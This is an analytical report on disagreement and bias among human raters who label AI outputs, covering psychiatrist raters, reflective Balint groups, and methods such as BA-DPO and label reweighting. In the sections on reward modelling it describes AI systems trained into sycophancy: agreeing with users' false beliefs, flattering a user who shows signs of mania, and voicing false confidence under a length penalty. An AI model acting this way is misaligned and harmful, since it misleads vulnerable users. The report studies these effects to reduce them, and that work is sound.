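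Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because they held different principles. An average of their scores would be an "arithmetic compromise" that matches nobody's clinical judgment, and a model trained on it would learn values that nobody chose. The researchers recommend that developers report reliability, keep the individual ratings and say whose outlook they used.

The study's figures are a less certain guide to the size of the disagreement. Contrary to what the researchers write, the negative alpha for boundaries does not mean that when one rater scored high the others scored low. If A had given every reply a 4 and C had given every reply a 2, they would have differed every time, while two scores drawn from their pooled ratings would differ only half the time. Alpha would then be 1 − 1/0.5, or −1, even though their scores never moved in opposite directions. The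 researchers also report that when A gave a 4, C gave a 2 in 96% of cases. But C gave a 2 in 92% of all cases, so the 96% figure adds almost no evidence that the two raters reacted in opposite ways.

The ICC can also be low because the replies were similar in quality. On average, a psychiatrist's score was only about half a point from the mean of the three. The researchers report that disagreement was highest for replies about suicide and self-harm, but in their own figures it was slightly higher for replies to people with hallucinations (0.602 points, against 0.598 for suicide). It was lowest for ADHD, at 0.461. The difference between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but only about a seventh of a point.

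The harm scores need checking before anyone relies on them, because the researchers may have described the scales backwards. They say that higher scores on the two harm scales meant more harm, and that C averaged 4.7 and 4.8. From the gaps they report, A must have averaged at least 4.0 on both, so A would have considered the typical reply very harmful while passing most replies as safe. If high scores actually meant little harm, C was the least worried about harm of the three, which contradicts the researchers' account of C as consistently strict.

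### Would more discussion have helped?

Jafari and colleagues doubt it. They argue that the psychiatrists had already had more preparation than most published projects report, and that C understood the boundaries scale but held a different view of what an AI must disclose. To agree, one of the psychiatrists would have had to give up a clinical philosophy. Agreement would also have suggested that discussion could find a correct answer, but as B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." On this view, a senior judge would only have produced an artificial consensus.

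Jafari and colleagues are right that a forced consensus can hide a real dispute, but their study can't show that better training would have failed. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the 90-minute training session raised agreement, lowered it or made no difference. The session covered eight scales, which left about 11 minutes for each, including practice. The raters in *ADAPTS* had to reach a set level of agreement before they started, and they kept meeting every week. Their job was easier to standardise because they were scoring symptoms on an established scale, but the comparison shows how much more training a project can give than a single meeting. Jafari and colleagues concede in their limitations that more calibration might address some of the differences.

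Three people are also too few to tell whether differences in scores come from outlook or personality. C may have given low marks out of concern for cultural context, or C may be a strict marker who cited culture when asked to explain the marks. A study of thirty psychiatrists, ten with each outlook, could show whether people who share an outlook also give similar scores.

Experts' explanations of their own scores deserve some caution. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small language model predict the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. They first gave the model each expert's professional background, then added the criteria the expert claimed to use. Adding the criteria made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine experts, and by about three percentage points on average.

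Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' judgment was tacit, or that the experts were rationalising when they described their criteria, which they did only after scoring. The technique for adding information to the model may also have worked poorly with longer descriptions. Whichever explanation is right, an expert can sincerely describe a principle that did not determine her scores. The psychiatrists, too, explained their scores only after giving them.

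In the dispute over boundaries, C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, while A accepted a suggestion to see a professional. The project might have handled this more simply by replacing the broad scale with two questions: "Does the reply say that it comes from an AI?" and "Does it suggest professional help?" A and C would probably have given the same answers to both. They would still disagree about whether a reply needs the reminder, but a company can decide that once, as policy, instead of leaving the disagreement hidden in 360 scores.

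Merging points on the scale, another common remedy, would have made the disagreement worse. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) groups expert ratings of 267 AI replies into inadequate (1 and 2) and adequate (3 to 5), which is a sensible way to check whether a reply meets a minimum standard. But A's scores for boundaries were 3, 4 and 5, and C's were nearly all 2, so the same cut-off would have turned a difference of a point or two into opposite verdicts on almost every reply.

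Some of the other disagreement may have come from missing information. B said that a rater has to imagine the person receiving the reply, and that two raters may imagine different people. Jafari and colleagues consider this a built-in limit of rating single replies. A project can tell raters the user's age, whether they live alone and whether they can afford a doctor, though not how their life will turn out. If the psychiatrists had agreed more after reading the same description, the disagreement it resolved would not have been about principle.

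### A test for error and principle

Project staff can learn a lot about a disagreement from what changes a rater's mind. After she records her judgment, they can show her a relevant fact, the applicable rule, or only her colleagues' votes, and let her answer again in private.

| What she sees | If she changes her judgment | What the project can do |
|---|---|---|
| A fact, such as that bleach damages wool | She probably didn't know it or overlooked it | Correct the label and teach the fact |
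| The rule, such as that the assistant may quote offensive lyrics | She had probably misread or forgotten it | Correct the label and clarify the instructions |
| Only that most colleagues disagree | She is probably deferring to them | Keep her original label |

A rater can reasonably defer to colleagues who know more than she does. But her new answer then only repeats theirs, so counting it as an independent vote would make the majority look stronger than it is.

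The test needs two safeguards. A rater may accept a supposed fact because her supervisor presented it, and workers in the MicroTalk prototype were easily swayed by bad arguments. The project should include some items on which the rater was right and the argument against her is weak. If she changes her answer just as often on those, she is not responding to the quality of the argument. The project should also randomly choose which kind of information she sees for each item, because once she has seen a fact, it can't measure the effect of the vote alone.

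A rater who sticks to her judgment after seeing the fact and the rule may have a principled objection, or she may be stubborn. Asking what would change her mind helps to tell which. C could have answered easily, because C would have given a high mark to a reply that included a one-line reminder that the user was talking to an AI.

Nobody gave the psychiatrists this test. The researchers could have told C that, for this project, a suggestion to see a professional was enough. If C had then given most replies a 4 while objecting that the rule was unsafe, C's original low scores would have come from an unclear scale, and the objection would be a useful comment on the policy. If C had still given them a 2, the disagreement would have been one of principle. A company that wanted its policy applied would then need a different rater, but a company that wanted to know what psychiatrists think should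 keep C's score of 2.

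## Reflective groups in clinical practice and their use for raters

The three psychiatrists met to discuss what makes an AI reply good. Clinicians also meet to discuss how their own feelings about a patient may be affecting their work. The best-known meetings of this kind are Balint groups, which the psychoanalyst Michael Balint and his wife Enid started in the 1950s. These groups may help doctors communicate and may protect them from burnout. There is little evidence on whether the groups improve judgment, because researchers have mostly asked participants how they feel.

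### How a reaction to a patient can distort judgment

A doctor who dreads seeing a patient may end the appointment early and miss a symptom. If she is fond of him, she may avoid asking how much he drinks. Psychiatrists call a clinician's emotional reaction to a patient countertransference. It is hard to notice because it feels like a fact about the patient, who just seems difficult or charming.

Walker, Sarkar and Bhalla (2024), in *The uptake and utility of a reflective practice group for psychiatry registrars*, give a fictional example based on topics from their own Balint group. Its members were trainee psychiatrists in a service for mentally ill offenders in Victoria, Australia. In the example, Ms W lives on a secure ward and has badly controlled diabetes. She eats snacks in secret, denies that she is diabetic, and rolls over in bed when a doctor comes to see her. The staff are frustrated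 and have lost hope of helping her.

The group suggests reasons for Ms W's behaviour. Food may comfort her, or her medication may be causing some of the weight gain. She may even want to be ill, because staff on the ward can generally touch patients only to examine or treat them. The group also considers that the staff may have picked up Ms W's sense of helplessness, and that they may fear an investigation if her health collapses. By the end, the group feels more sympathetic towards her.

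That sympathy could make her care kinder and lead a doctor to check something he had overlooked, such as the medication. But nobody in the example finds out whether any of the explanations is right, so a group could replace an unfair story about a patient with a kinder one that is also wrong.

### A Balint session, step by step

DFCM (2025), the family medicine department at the University of Toronto, describes the method in an announcement for an online group:

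1. The leader asks who has a case. A doctor volunteers and tells the story from memory, without notes, while the others listen without interrupting. She usually picks a patient who has stayed on her mind, perhaps because he made her angry or anxious.
2. The others ask questions of fact to fill gaps in the story. They can ask how old the patient is, but not yet how he makes her feel.
3. The doctor mutes herself and moves back from the screen. The others discuss what she and the patient might each be feeling, and why. They can mention any reaction to the story, even one that doesn't follow logically from it, but they don't give advice or propose solutions.
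4. The leader invites the doctor back to describe what it was like to listen.

Walker and colleagues explain that speaking without notes brings out the presenter's feelings instead of the clinical details. But the group then hears an account shaped by those feelings and can't check it against the patient's records.

The third step, in which the presenter withdraws from the discussion, is newer than the rest, and group leaders disagree about it. *Sitting in — or Sitting out?* (Tyndale and Salinsky, 2010) reports a debate among leaders in London. Supporters said that the step stops the group from interrogating the presenter. In one case, a group kept pressing a doctor to say why she found a patient repulsive, and she didn't know. Once she withdrew, the others talked more freely and came up with ideas. Opponents said that the presenter's absence makes the discussion less lively, that returning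 can be awkward, and that the presenter may feel as rejected as the patient in the case. The leaders agreed that there should be no rule.

The leader has to keep the group from turning into an ordinary case conference. Johnson, Nease and colleagues (2023) studied evaluations of 21 leaders at an American workshop and found that effective leaders protect the presenter from interrogation, encourage speculation, hold off early solutions and tolerate silence.

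A group needs time to build trust. *Becoming the kind of doctor that you want to be* (Ryding and Birr, 2021) describes a typical group as about eight doctors who meet for 90 minutes every second week. Everything they say is confidential, everyone gets a respectful hearing, and they discuss professional rather than private problems.

### Other kinds of group

Schwartz Rounds are larger and more public. *Effectiveness of a group intervention to reduce the psychological distress* (Dawson, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes them as one-hour meetings, usually monthly, in which staff from across a healthcare organisation discuss the emotional and social demands of caring for patients. Doctors, porters and managers can all attend.

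*Defining the passage of wisdom* (Miller, Weightman and colleagues, 2024) describes peer supervision groups of five to ten psychiatrists who discuss complex cases, treatment decisions and new research. Peer groups can offer technical explanations and advice, which Balint groups avoid.

The therapist Tom Andersen introduced reflecting teams to family therapy in 1987. Malcolm-McKay (2025), in *Reflecting Teams in practice*, explains that the team first watches a therapist talk with a family, then tentatively discusses what it noticed while the family listens. Finally, the family says which ideas were useful. This gives the family a chance to reject a wrong explanation, which Ms W never had.

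### Effects on communication, empathy and burnout

*Balint groups for improving the ability of doctors and medical students* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 studies with 3,364 participants, mostly in China. The reviewers could combine results from only 13 studies. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. I² is roughly the share of the variation in results between studies that chance does not explain.

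| Outcome | Studies | Effect (95% confidence interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Compared with a control group* | | | |
| Communication | 5 | 1.26 (0.97 to 1.56) | 0% |
| Empathy | 6 | 2.40 (1.31 to 3.49) | 96% |
| Anxiety | 3 | −0.79 (−1.39 to −0.19) | 71% |
| *Compared with the same people beforehand* | | | |
| Emotional exhaustion | 3 | −1.62 (−3.21 to −0.03) | 88% |
| Feeling of achieving little | 3 | −1.22 (−2.26 to −0.17) | 74% |
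| Cynicism | 3 | −0.90 (−1.91 to 0.10) | 75% |

The effect on empathy is too large to take at face value. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant would score higher on empathy than about 99% of the control group. Participants rated their own empathy, and they may have learned in the group how an empathetic doctor is supposed to answer. Xu and colleagues also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Results varied enormously among the Chinese studies but were consistent among the better French ones.

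The result for communication is more consistent, but only because the researchers separated out two studies that combined Balint groups with other teaching. With those two included, the effect was 2.31 and I² was 93%. None of the five remaining studies had a low risk of bias, and only two of the 56 studies in the review did. The results for anxiety and burnout were fragile, and Xu and colleagues consider the evidence on both too weak for reliable conclusions.

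One trial in the review shows how a group might protect people without making them feel much better. Huang, Harsh and colleagues (2020), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Balint Groups to Prevent Burnout Among Residents*, randomly assigned 36 first-year hospital doctors in Shanghai to a Balint group or a waiting list. The Balint participants attended two lectures and ten one-hour sessions over six months. Their average score for emotional exhaustion fell slightly, from 16.9 to 15.0, which could easily be chance, while the waiting-list doctors' average rose from 15.8 to 22.2. The waiting-list doctors also became more detached from their patients, while the Balint participants did not. The two groups did not differ significantly in job satisfaction or sense of accomplishment.

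The doctors on the waiting list received nothing, so any regular hour with sympathetic colleagues might have worked as well. The participants also knew which group they were in when they reported their own exhaustion. Changes in exhaustion varied widely among the doctors on the waiting list, so a few who were doing very badly may account for much of the difference between the groups.

The evidence on Schwartz Rounds comes from more typical working conditions. *A realist informed mixed-methods evaluation of Schwartz Center Rounds® in England* (Maben, Taylor, Dawson and colleagues, 2018) evaluated them nationally. According to a short summary by the Point of Care Foundation, which supports Rounds in the UK, staff who attended regularly had less psychological distress, better teamwork and more empathy. Dawson and colleagues, from the same research team, describe their evaluation as quasi-experimental,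 meaning that staff were not randomly assigned. Regular attenders may have had lighter workloads or more helpful managers, which could also have reduced their distress.

### Did anyone measure judgment?

None of these results shows that a group made anyone's judgments more accurate. Huang and colleagues measured burnout and job satisfaction, and Dawson and colleagues studied distress, engagement, compassion and self-reflection. None of the scales that Xu and colleagues name tests accuracy of judgment. Many of the studies they reviewed used the researchers' own questionnaires, but the vast majority relied on participants' self-reports. One trial in the review did assess doctors' performance, but the skill was breaking bad news, and the Balint group was the comparison for a different course.

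The nearest evidence on whether reflective groups improve judgment is doctors' opinions of their own. Ryding and Birr interviewed 19 Swedish doctors who had belonged to a Balint group for at least 18 months. Some believed they had become better at diagnosis because difficult patients took up less of their mental energy. This is plausible, but one participant said they did not know whether to credit the group or another year and a half of experience. The doctors in the trial of a rating workshop also felt more confident afterwards but were no more accurate.

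*Racial Trauma and Unconscious Racial Bias* (Paris and Almeida Borges, 2025) describes a training session aimed at unconscious racial bias. Ten psychiatry trainees in England attended a 45-minute lecture, reflected in small groups for 20 minutes and then held a joint discussion. Six of them filled in forms before and after the session. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence in understanding racial trauma rose from 3 to 3.5, and in applying the idea at work from 2 to 3. The researchers did not test whether the trainees treated patients differently. With six respondents and no control group, the results show little more than that the trainees liked the session.

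The researchers' first attempt, a separate group on race and equality, is more informative. They invited 103 trainees but cancelled the group because only two signed up. When they raised the low sign-up in a weekly Balint group, members said they were afraid of revealing a prejudice in front of colleagues. A group can help with a bias only if people are willing to talk about it. Raters may find it easy to admit that they favour long answers, but harder to admit that they trust an answer less when the user writes in a particular dialect.

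### A psychiatrist's proposal for preference data

Even if a group helps raters notice their reactions, they still need to know which answer is better. In *When AI Colludes*, Tahseen (2026) argues that psychiatrists could help with this when an AI system deals with mental health. Psychiatrists learn that a patient's account can be sincere and still unreliable. A patient who fears detention may play down his symptoms, while someone who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate them. Psychiatrists call it collusion when a clinician accepts such an account without checking it against observation, medical history or what relatives say.

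Tahseen thinks something similar can happen when developers train AI systems on preference labels. It requires an account of unknown reliability, a reward for agreeing with that account and no way to check it. Suppose a user claims that his neighbours are sending him messages through the radio. A rater who sees only the text may prefer the answer that treats his claim as true, and training then makes similar answers more likely.

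Some evidence suggests that people reward such answers. Tahseen cites an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Among conversations with user feedback, those with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or choices got a thumbs up more often than average. But people who leave feedback are not typical users, and the analysis could not confirm that anyone's beliefs had changed.

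Tahseen proposes written criteria, developed with clinicians, for when a rater should prefer an answer that gently challenges the user. The criteria would cover psychosis, mania, crises and cases where the user has something to gain from a distorted account. Developers would measure how well raters agree when they use the criteria, then test the model before and after training on the new labels.

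This resembles frame-of-reference training more than a Balint group because it gives raters a standard, so it would not suit a panel recruited to express its own views. Agreement between raters would not show whether the criteria help users, and neither would testing the model against the same criteria. Tahseen acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether involving clinicians in labelling makes AI systems safer, and recommends outside audits and a role for people who have lived with mental illness.

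### An adapted session for AI raters

None of the studies above involved people who rate AI outputs. PLLuM's raters held group debriefings, but they discussed edge cases rather than their own feelings. The following invented session illustrates how a project might adapt the Balint method.

A user writes that he has stopped taking his medication, barely sleeps and has worked out how to end world poverty. He adds that his sister won't listen. In one answer, the AI praises his courage and compares him to misunderstood great thinkers. In the other, it acknowledges his excitement, asks about his sleep and urges him to call his doctor. Working alone, eight raters compare the two answers and record their choices before they meet.

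Ines, the imaginary rater who prefers long answers, offers to present the case. She chose the flattering answer and has felt uneasy about it since. Speaking from memory, she says that she had spent the morning on messages about suicide and was relieved to meet a happy user. The second answer seemed to spoil his mood. The others ask what the user said about his medication and how many similar messages she had rated that day.

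Ines then turns off her camera and listens. One rater says the second answer reminded him of being told off at school. Another was frightened for the user and wanted the conversation to end. A third felt sorry for the sister, whom nobody had mentioned. When someone starts to quote the company's policy on medical advice, the leader asks him to save it for the next calibration session.

Ines comes back and says she had been protecting her own good mood as much as the user's. Nobody tells her to change her label, and the leader doesn't announce the right answer, so a rater could leave understanding her feelings better but still misunderstanding the policy.

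The project would then test whether the session had worked, which a Balint group does not do. The new pairs should include some in which the warm answer is better, such as one that simply congratulates a user who has found a job after a long illness. The comparison group would need as much paid time away from rating, because a rest alone might help.

### What might carry over

Reflective groups are most likely to help raters who handle disturbing material. Like clinicians, these raters read about suicide and abuse and have to make careful decisions while upset. Other professions have adopted the method too. *Balint Group Process* (Sternlieb and Knowlton) mentions that educators now use Balint groups.

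Many raters also work remotely and alone. The Swedish family doctors valued their groups partly because they had few other chances to share their feelings with colleagues, and one said the group was the only time to reflect during working hours. Meeting online seems feasible. *Engaging Virtually* covers 28 online Schwartz Rounds during and after the COVID-19 pandemic, with an average attendance of about 95. Participants who answered a survey reported feeling less isolated, though only 557 completed it, out of a total attendance of 2,664.

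Relieving raters' distress would be worthwhile even if it didn't improve their ratings. If strain pushes raters towards comforting answers, which is still unproven, a reflective group might also reduce that bias by easing the strain, without teaching them anything about judgment.

### What might not

A doctor often sees the same patient again, so she can try the group's ideas at the next appointment and find out whether they help. Ines will probably never hear from the user again, so she can't learn from what happens to him. Her reaction may also matter less, because it affects one label among hundreds instead of a relationship that lasts for years. But it would do more harm if she reacted the same way to every user like him.

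Payment is another obstacle. IBM's external workers were paid for each accepted conversation, so an unpaid hour of reflection would have cost them income. NIHR's *A reflective group activity supports healthcare staff in England*, a summary from Britain's public funder of health research, concludes that Rounds work well only if employers help people with heavy workloads or little control over their time to attend. Even with salaried doctors, Walker and colleagues had to cancel several sessions because too few members could come.

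Confidentiality is harder to guarantee in a rating company than in a clinic. The Toronto leaders take no notes, so doctors can speak freely. A rating company may want a record of why a rater chose a harmful answer, and could use it to dismiss her. Raters who suspect this will probably keep to safe subjects. An outside leader who reports nothing to the company would reduce the risk, but the company would then have to judge the group's value by the raters' later work.

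Ryding and Birr warn that reflective groups do not suit everyone and that a member who doesn't fit in may suffer. Some of their participants had felt scrutinised in an earlier student group whose leader hardly spoke. Walker and colleagues insist that attendance should be voluntary, but the raters who agree to come may then be the ones who already reflect on their work.

Reflective groups would probably cost too much to run for every rater. If a company with 300 raters put them in groups of eight for 90 minutes every two weeks, each round would need 38 sessions and take up 450 hours of rating time. At the £9 an hour that Arzberger and colleagues paid, that comes to £4,050, excluding pay for the group leaders, who need special training. With one case per session, the groups would examine 38 cases each round, while 300 raters who each judge 200 pairs a day would judge 60,000 pairs in a single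 day. A company could more realistically offer groups to the small teams that rate outputs about suicide, abuse and delusions, and use cheaper methods to correct a preference for long answers.

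## What better ratings do to the trained model, compared with other remedies

A company can also leave its raters' preference for long answers alone and correct for it while training the model. Some of these corrections have removed much of a bias in experiments, but most work only if someone already knows which bias to look for. Whether they work better than training raters depends partly on how a bias in the ratings changes as the model learns from them.

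### How a bias enters the reward model

Most reward models rest on an equation that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that a rater's odds of choosing an answer depend only on how much better the answer is. A taste for length adds a second term:

log-odds of choosing A = (quality of A − quality of B) + *b* × (length of A − length of B)

If two answers are equally good but answer A is one unit longer (say, 100 words), raters choose A 69% of the time when *b* is 0.8. If training halves *b* to 0.4, that falls to 60%.

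A standard reward model has no separate term for length, so it learns from raters' choices to add 0.8 points for every extra 100 words, as if length were quality. If answer A is 100 words longer than B but actually 0.6 points worse, A still gets a reward 0.2 points higher. If *b*, the number of points added per extra 100 words, were 0.4 instead, B's reward would be 0.2 points higher.

Collecting more labels reduces noise but does not change the bias *b*. With 100 comparisons of equally good answers, raters would typically choose the longer one between 60% and 78% of the time. With 10,000, that range narrows to 68% to 70%. The developer can then measure the bias precisely, but taking a majority vote would not remove it.

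Reward models can also exaggerate what they learn. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how five features, such as padding and jargon, correlated with choices between answers they had rewritten. The average correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model, so people were slightly less likely to choose answers with these features, while the reward model tended to score those answers higher. Better labels would give a reward model less bias to learn, but it might still exaggerate the bias that remained.

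### Why optimisation can enlarge a small bias

The developer next trains the assistant to write answers that score highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this step mathematically. In the paper's idealised version, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(pressure × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Pressure is how strongly training favours high scores over staying close to the original model.

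The same formula shows what happens to a bias towards length. The table assumes that the original model writes a long and a short answer equally often and that both are equally good.

| Pressure | Long answers if *b* = 0.8 | Long answers if *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 69% | 60% |
| 5 | 98% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Raters who choose the longer answer 69% of the time can produce an assistant that almost always writes long answers. Halving their bias helps, but if training optimises strongly for their ratings, the assistant still writes mostly long answers. The developer could get the same result for length by optimising half as strongly, but training would then also do less to improve the quality of the answers.

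Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief. They show that under weak optimization pressure, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing answers with extreme rewards can be enough to increase it. If the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, training has little sycophancy to amplify. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect the same mechanism to amplify any bias that comes from raters' strain.

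Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies produced more sycophancy on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score, and less on the others. The experiment started with finished reward models, so it doesn't show that human raters caused the problem.

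A simulation in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of what better ratings might achieve. It used questions with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. A famous example describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many people choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. The researchers labelled the tempting answer as preferred in a fixed share of comparisons, without using human raters, and trained models on the result.

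When half the labels favoured the tempting wrong answer, the trained model was right 47.9% of the time. When three quarters did, it was right 1.8% of the time, and raising the share to five sixths made no difference. A course that reduced raters' errors from five sixths to three quarters would therefore not have improved this model, but reducing them from three quarters to a half would have raised its accuracy by about 46 percentage points. Real raters' error rates would vary between questions, so the change would probably be less abrupt.

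### Clearer instructions and independent judges

Rewriting the instructions is inexpensive, but it needs someone who can put the standard into words. Its measured effects on ratings of AI outputs are modest. Clark and colleagues' written advice on spotting machine-generated text did not clearly improve accuracy, and only one of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' reworded questions clearly had the intended effect.

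A rubric can also create a shared bias, because all raters follow the same rule even if it is a bad one. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites research on "instruction bias", in which the instructions influence raters in ways that can make a model look better than it is. If a rubric favours numbered steps, for example, raters will reward them in both training and testing, whether or not the steps help users.

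Shapira and colleagues suggest another cheap change, which is to have one person write a prompt and another judge the answers. A rater who asks a question based on her own misconception may prefer the answer that repeats it. The researchers have not tested this idea.

### Estimating a bias and removing it

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, build a bias term into Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. The developer names a feature that a computer can detect, such as being much longer than the other answer. The equation then includes each rater's bias towards it:

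log-odds of choosing A = (reward of A − reward of B) + rater's bias × (feature in A − feature in B)

The feature counts as 1 if an answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. When a rater who prefers long answers chooses the longer one, her bias explains part of the choice, so the assistant learns less from it than if she had chosen the shorter one. If nobody knows which rater made which choice, the method can estimate one bias for the whole group.

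The researchers tested the method on planted and real biases. To plant a bias, they signed existing answers with first names typical of women or men and of Black or white people. They simulated 60 raters who on average favoured women's names and Black names, though a third of them were biased against Black names. The real biases, towards longer answers and Markdown formatting such as headings and lists, came from 30,847 judgments by 227 people in a public dataset called MultiPref.

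The table shows how often each feature appeared in the models' answers. For length, it shows the average number of tokens (words or parts of words) per answer. Ranges show the results for two versions of BA-DPO.

| Bias | Model size (parameters) | Before | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's names (planted) | 0.5 billion | 50% | 96% | 54–55% |
| | 8 billion | 47% | 97% | 49% |
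| Black names (planted) | 0.5 billion | 52% | 99% | 60–61% |
| | 8 billion | 52% | 99% | 55–56% |
| Length (real) | 0.5 billion | 289 tokens | 385 tokens | 335–341 tokens |
| | 8 billion | 310 tokens | 378 tokens | 344–347 tokens |
| Markdown (real) | 0.5 billion | 58% | 62% | 58–59% |
| | 8 billion | 56% | 57% | 54% |

BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards the planted names and about half of the added length. DPO barely changed how often answers contained Markdown, so the researchers also checked how well each model predicted raters' choices. The models trained with DPO were about 7 percentage points more accurate when only one answer had Markdown, which suggests that they had learned the raters' preference for it. BA-DPO nearly eliminated this gap in the smaller model and halved it in the larger one. An automated judge's scores showed no loss of quality in the tests with names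 and Markdown. The scores for the length test are hard to interpret because the judge gave longer answers higher marks.

The planted test favoured BA-DPO because the simulated raters chose answers using the same equation that BA-DPO fits. In the test with real raters, nobody knows how much of their preference for longer answers was bias, because longer answers are sometimes better. The starting model had also learned from the answers most raters chose, so its own answers may have been too long before DPO began.

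The method's most important limit is that labels alone can't separate a bias that all raters share from real quality. If raters choose the longer of two answers 69% of the time, they may have a bias of 0.8 points towards length when it deserves none, or they may be unbiased and length may deserve 0.8 points. Both explanations predict the same choices, so no number of labels can distinguish them. Ferrara and colleagues prove that labels can show how raters' biases differ, but not what the average bias is.

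The developer therefore has to decide how often the feature should appear. By default, BA-DPO aims to keep the starting model's rate, along with any bias in that rate. The developer can instead set a target, such as equal numbers of women's and men's names. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a small set of judgments from people known to be unbiased could supply the average to aim for. A project could train a few raters thoroughly, confirm that padding no longer sways them, and use their labels to correct the other raters' labels.

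The estimates could also help a trainer. In the simulation, raters' estimated biases correlated closely with the planted ones (0.95 and 0.98). If this also works with real raters, a project could include the estimates in individual feedback reports.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter and colleagues ask an AI judge whether each label looks biased. The judge estimates the probability *d* that the chosen answer reflects a mental short cut, and a formula turns it into a weight:

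weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k* × (*t* − *d*)))

*t* is the threshold at which the weight falls to a half, and *k* controls how sharply it falls. With a *t* of 0.5 and a *k* of 10, a label with a 90% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.02, and one with a 20% chance gets 0.95. The weight replaces a constant in the Bradley-Terry equation that represents how rational raters are. The judge assesses the chosen answer and not just the question, so when a rater avoids the trap in a tricky question, the label still gets almost full weight.

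When three quarters of the labels were biased, this adjustment raised the trained model's accuracy from 1.8% to 67.6%. The model had scored 42.4% before any training. With the adjustment, accuracy ranged from 53.5% when five sixths of the labels were biased to 82.7% when half were, so better ratings would still have helped.

The adjustment depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. The trained model improved by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point on four biases where the judge's accuracy was close to chance. The researchers also needed 20 examples of each bias with known answers, so that they could reverse the judge's verdicts where it was consistently wrong.

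The study used no real raters, so it can't show how well the judge would recognise a person's bias in a choice between two ordinary answers. The researchers also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since an AI decides which stated preferences to discount. Discounting preferences would be hard to justify for a representative panel whose votes are supposed to count.

### When fixing one bias makes another worse

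Penalising one feature in training can push a model towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward that fell as answers got longer. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84% and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had left confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged. The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages the model from expressing doubt, because doing so takes extra words.

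Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar effect with an earlier correction for length. At its published strength, the correction cut answers to an average of 138 tokens and raised the share of answers with Markdown to 70%, which was higher than under ordinary DPO. A weaker version didn't have this effect, but made the model favour shorter answers. BA-DPO has a related weakness. When the researchers named only one of the two planted biases, the method removed only part of that bias and left the other in place.

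Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the reward model by adding examples in which the rejected answer was padded, vague or full of jargon. Its choices then differed from people's in 32.5% of comparisons on average, down from 39.4%. The disagreement rate fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness but only 3.4 for length. It rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery, because the reward models had not originally favoured these features more than people did.

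Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on such corrections, and none reported enough evidence to show that its correction had removed a bias without creating another. They prove that testing on a fixed set of answers can't show this, because the trained model will write different answers. Developers also need to check the new answers for accuracy and for biases the correction did not target.

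The same problem could affect rater training. Raters who learn to distrust length might rely on a confident tone instead, and a course tested only on padded answers would still look successful.

### Help from AI, or AI instead of raters

An AI critic comments on answers before a person judges them. It might point out that bleach damages wool, which even a fair-minded rater may not know. The critic helps only if it is usually right and raters can tell when it is wrong. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers checking suggested figures missed most of the errors that they could spot only by applying the rules. Raters might miss a critic's subtler mistakes too, and if they all see the same mistaken comment, they will share the error.

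In *RLTHF* (2025), an AI labels the data first, and the developers use the pattern of a reward model's scores to choose which labels people should correct. The researchers report that models trained on the corrected data outperformed models trained entirely on human labels. This is a promising use of scarce human time, but better performance does not show that any particular bias shrank.

Other developers need no new human labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, takes its rewards from an existing public reward model. Its developers still added a length penalty, so replacing the raters did not remove the need to control length.

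Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for AI feedback based on explicit rules, because it could avoid human raters' biases. But AI judges have biases of their own. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured a preference for flattery, and Norman and colleagues found position bias in some models. When a single AI judge labels a whole dataset, the same bias affects every label, and there are no other raters whose disagreement might expose it.

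### Errors each remedy can't reach

Bias training doesn't give raters more knowledge or time. A fair-minded rater can still miss a factual error, and nobody can check a long program in three minutes. These problems call for expert raters, longer deadlines, or automated tests.

Statistical adjustment can't recover a fact that no rater knew. It also can't correct a bias that nobody has identified, because the equation has no term for it. If all raters share a bias, statistical adjustment can't correct it without reference ratings that reveal it, and dropping inconsistent raters won't remove it either.

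Written explanations can sometimes reveal an error that isn't visible in the labels, as they did with Tang and colleagues' linguists. A team that finds such an error can retrain the raters, add a term to the equation, or do both.

### From trained raters to a trained model

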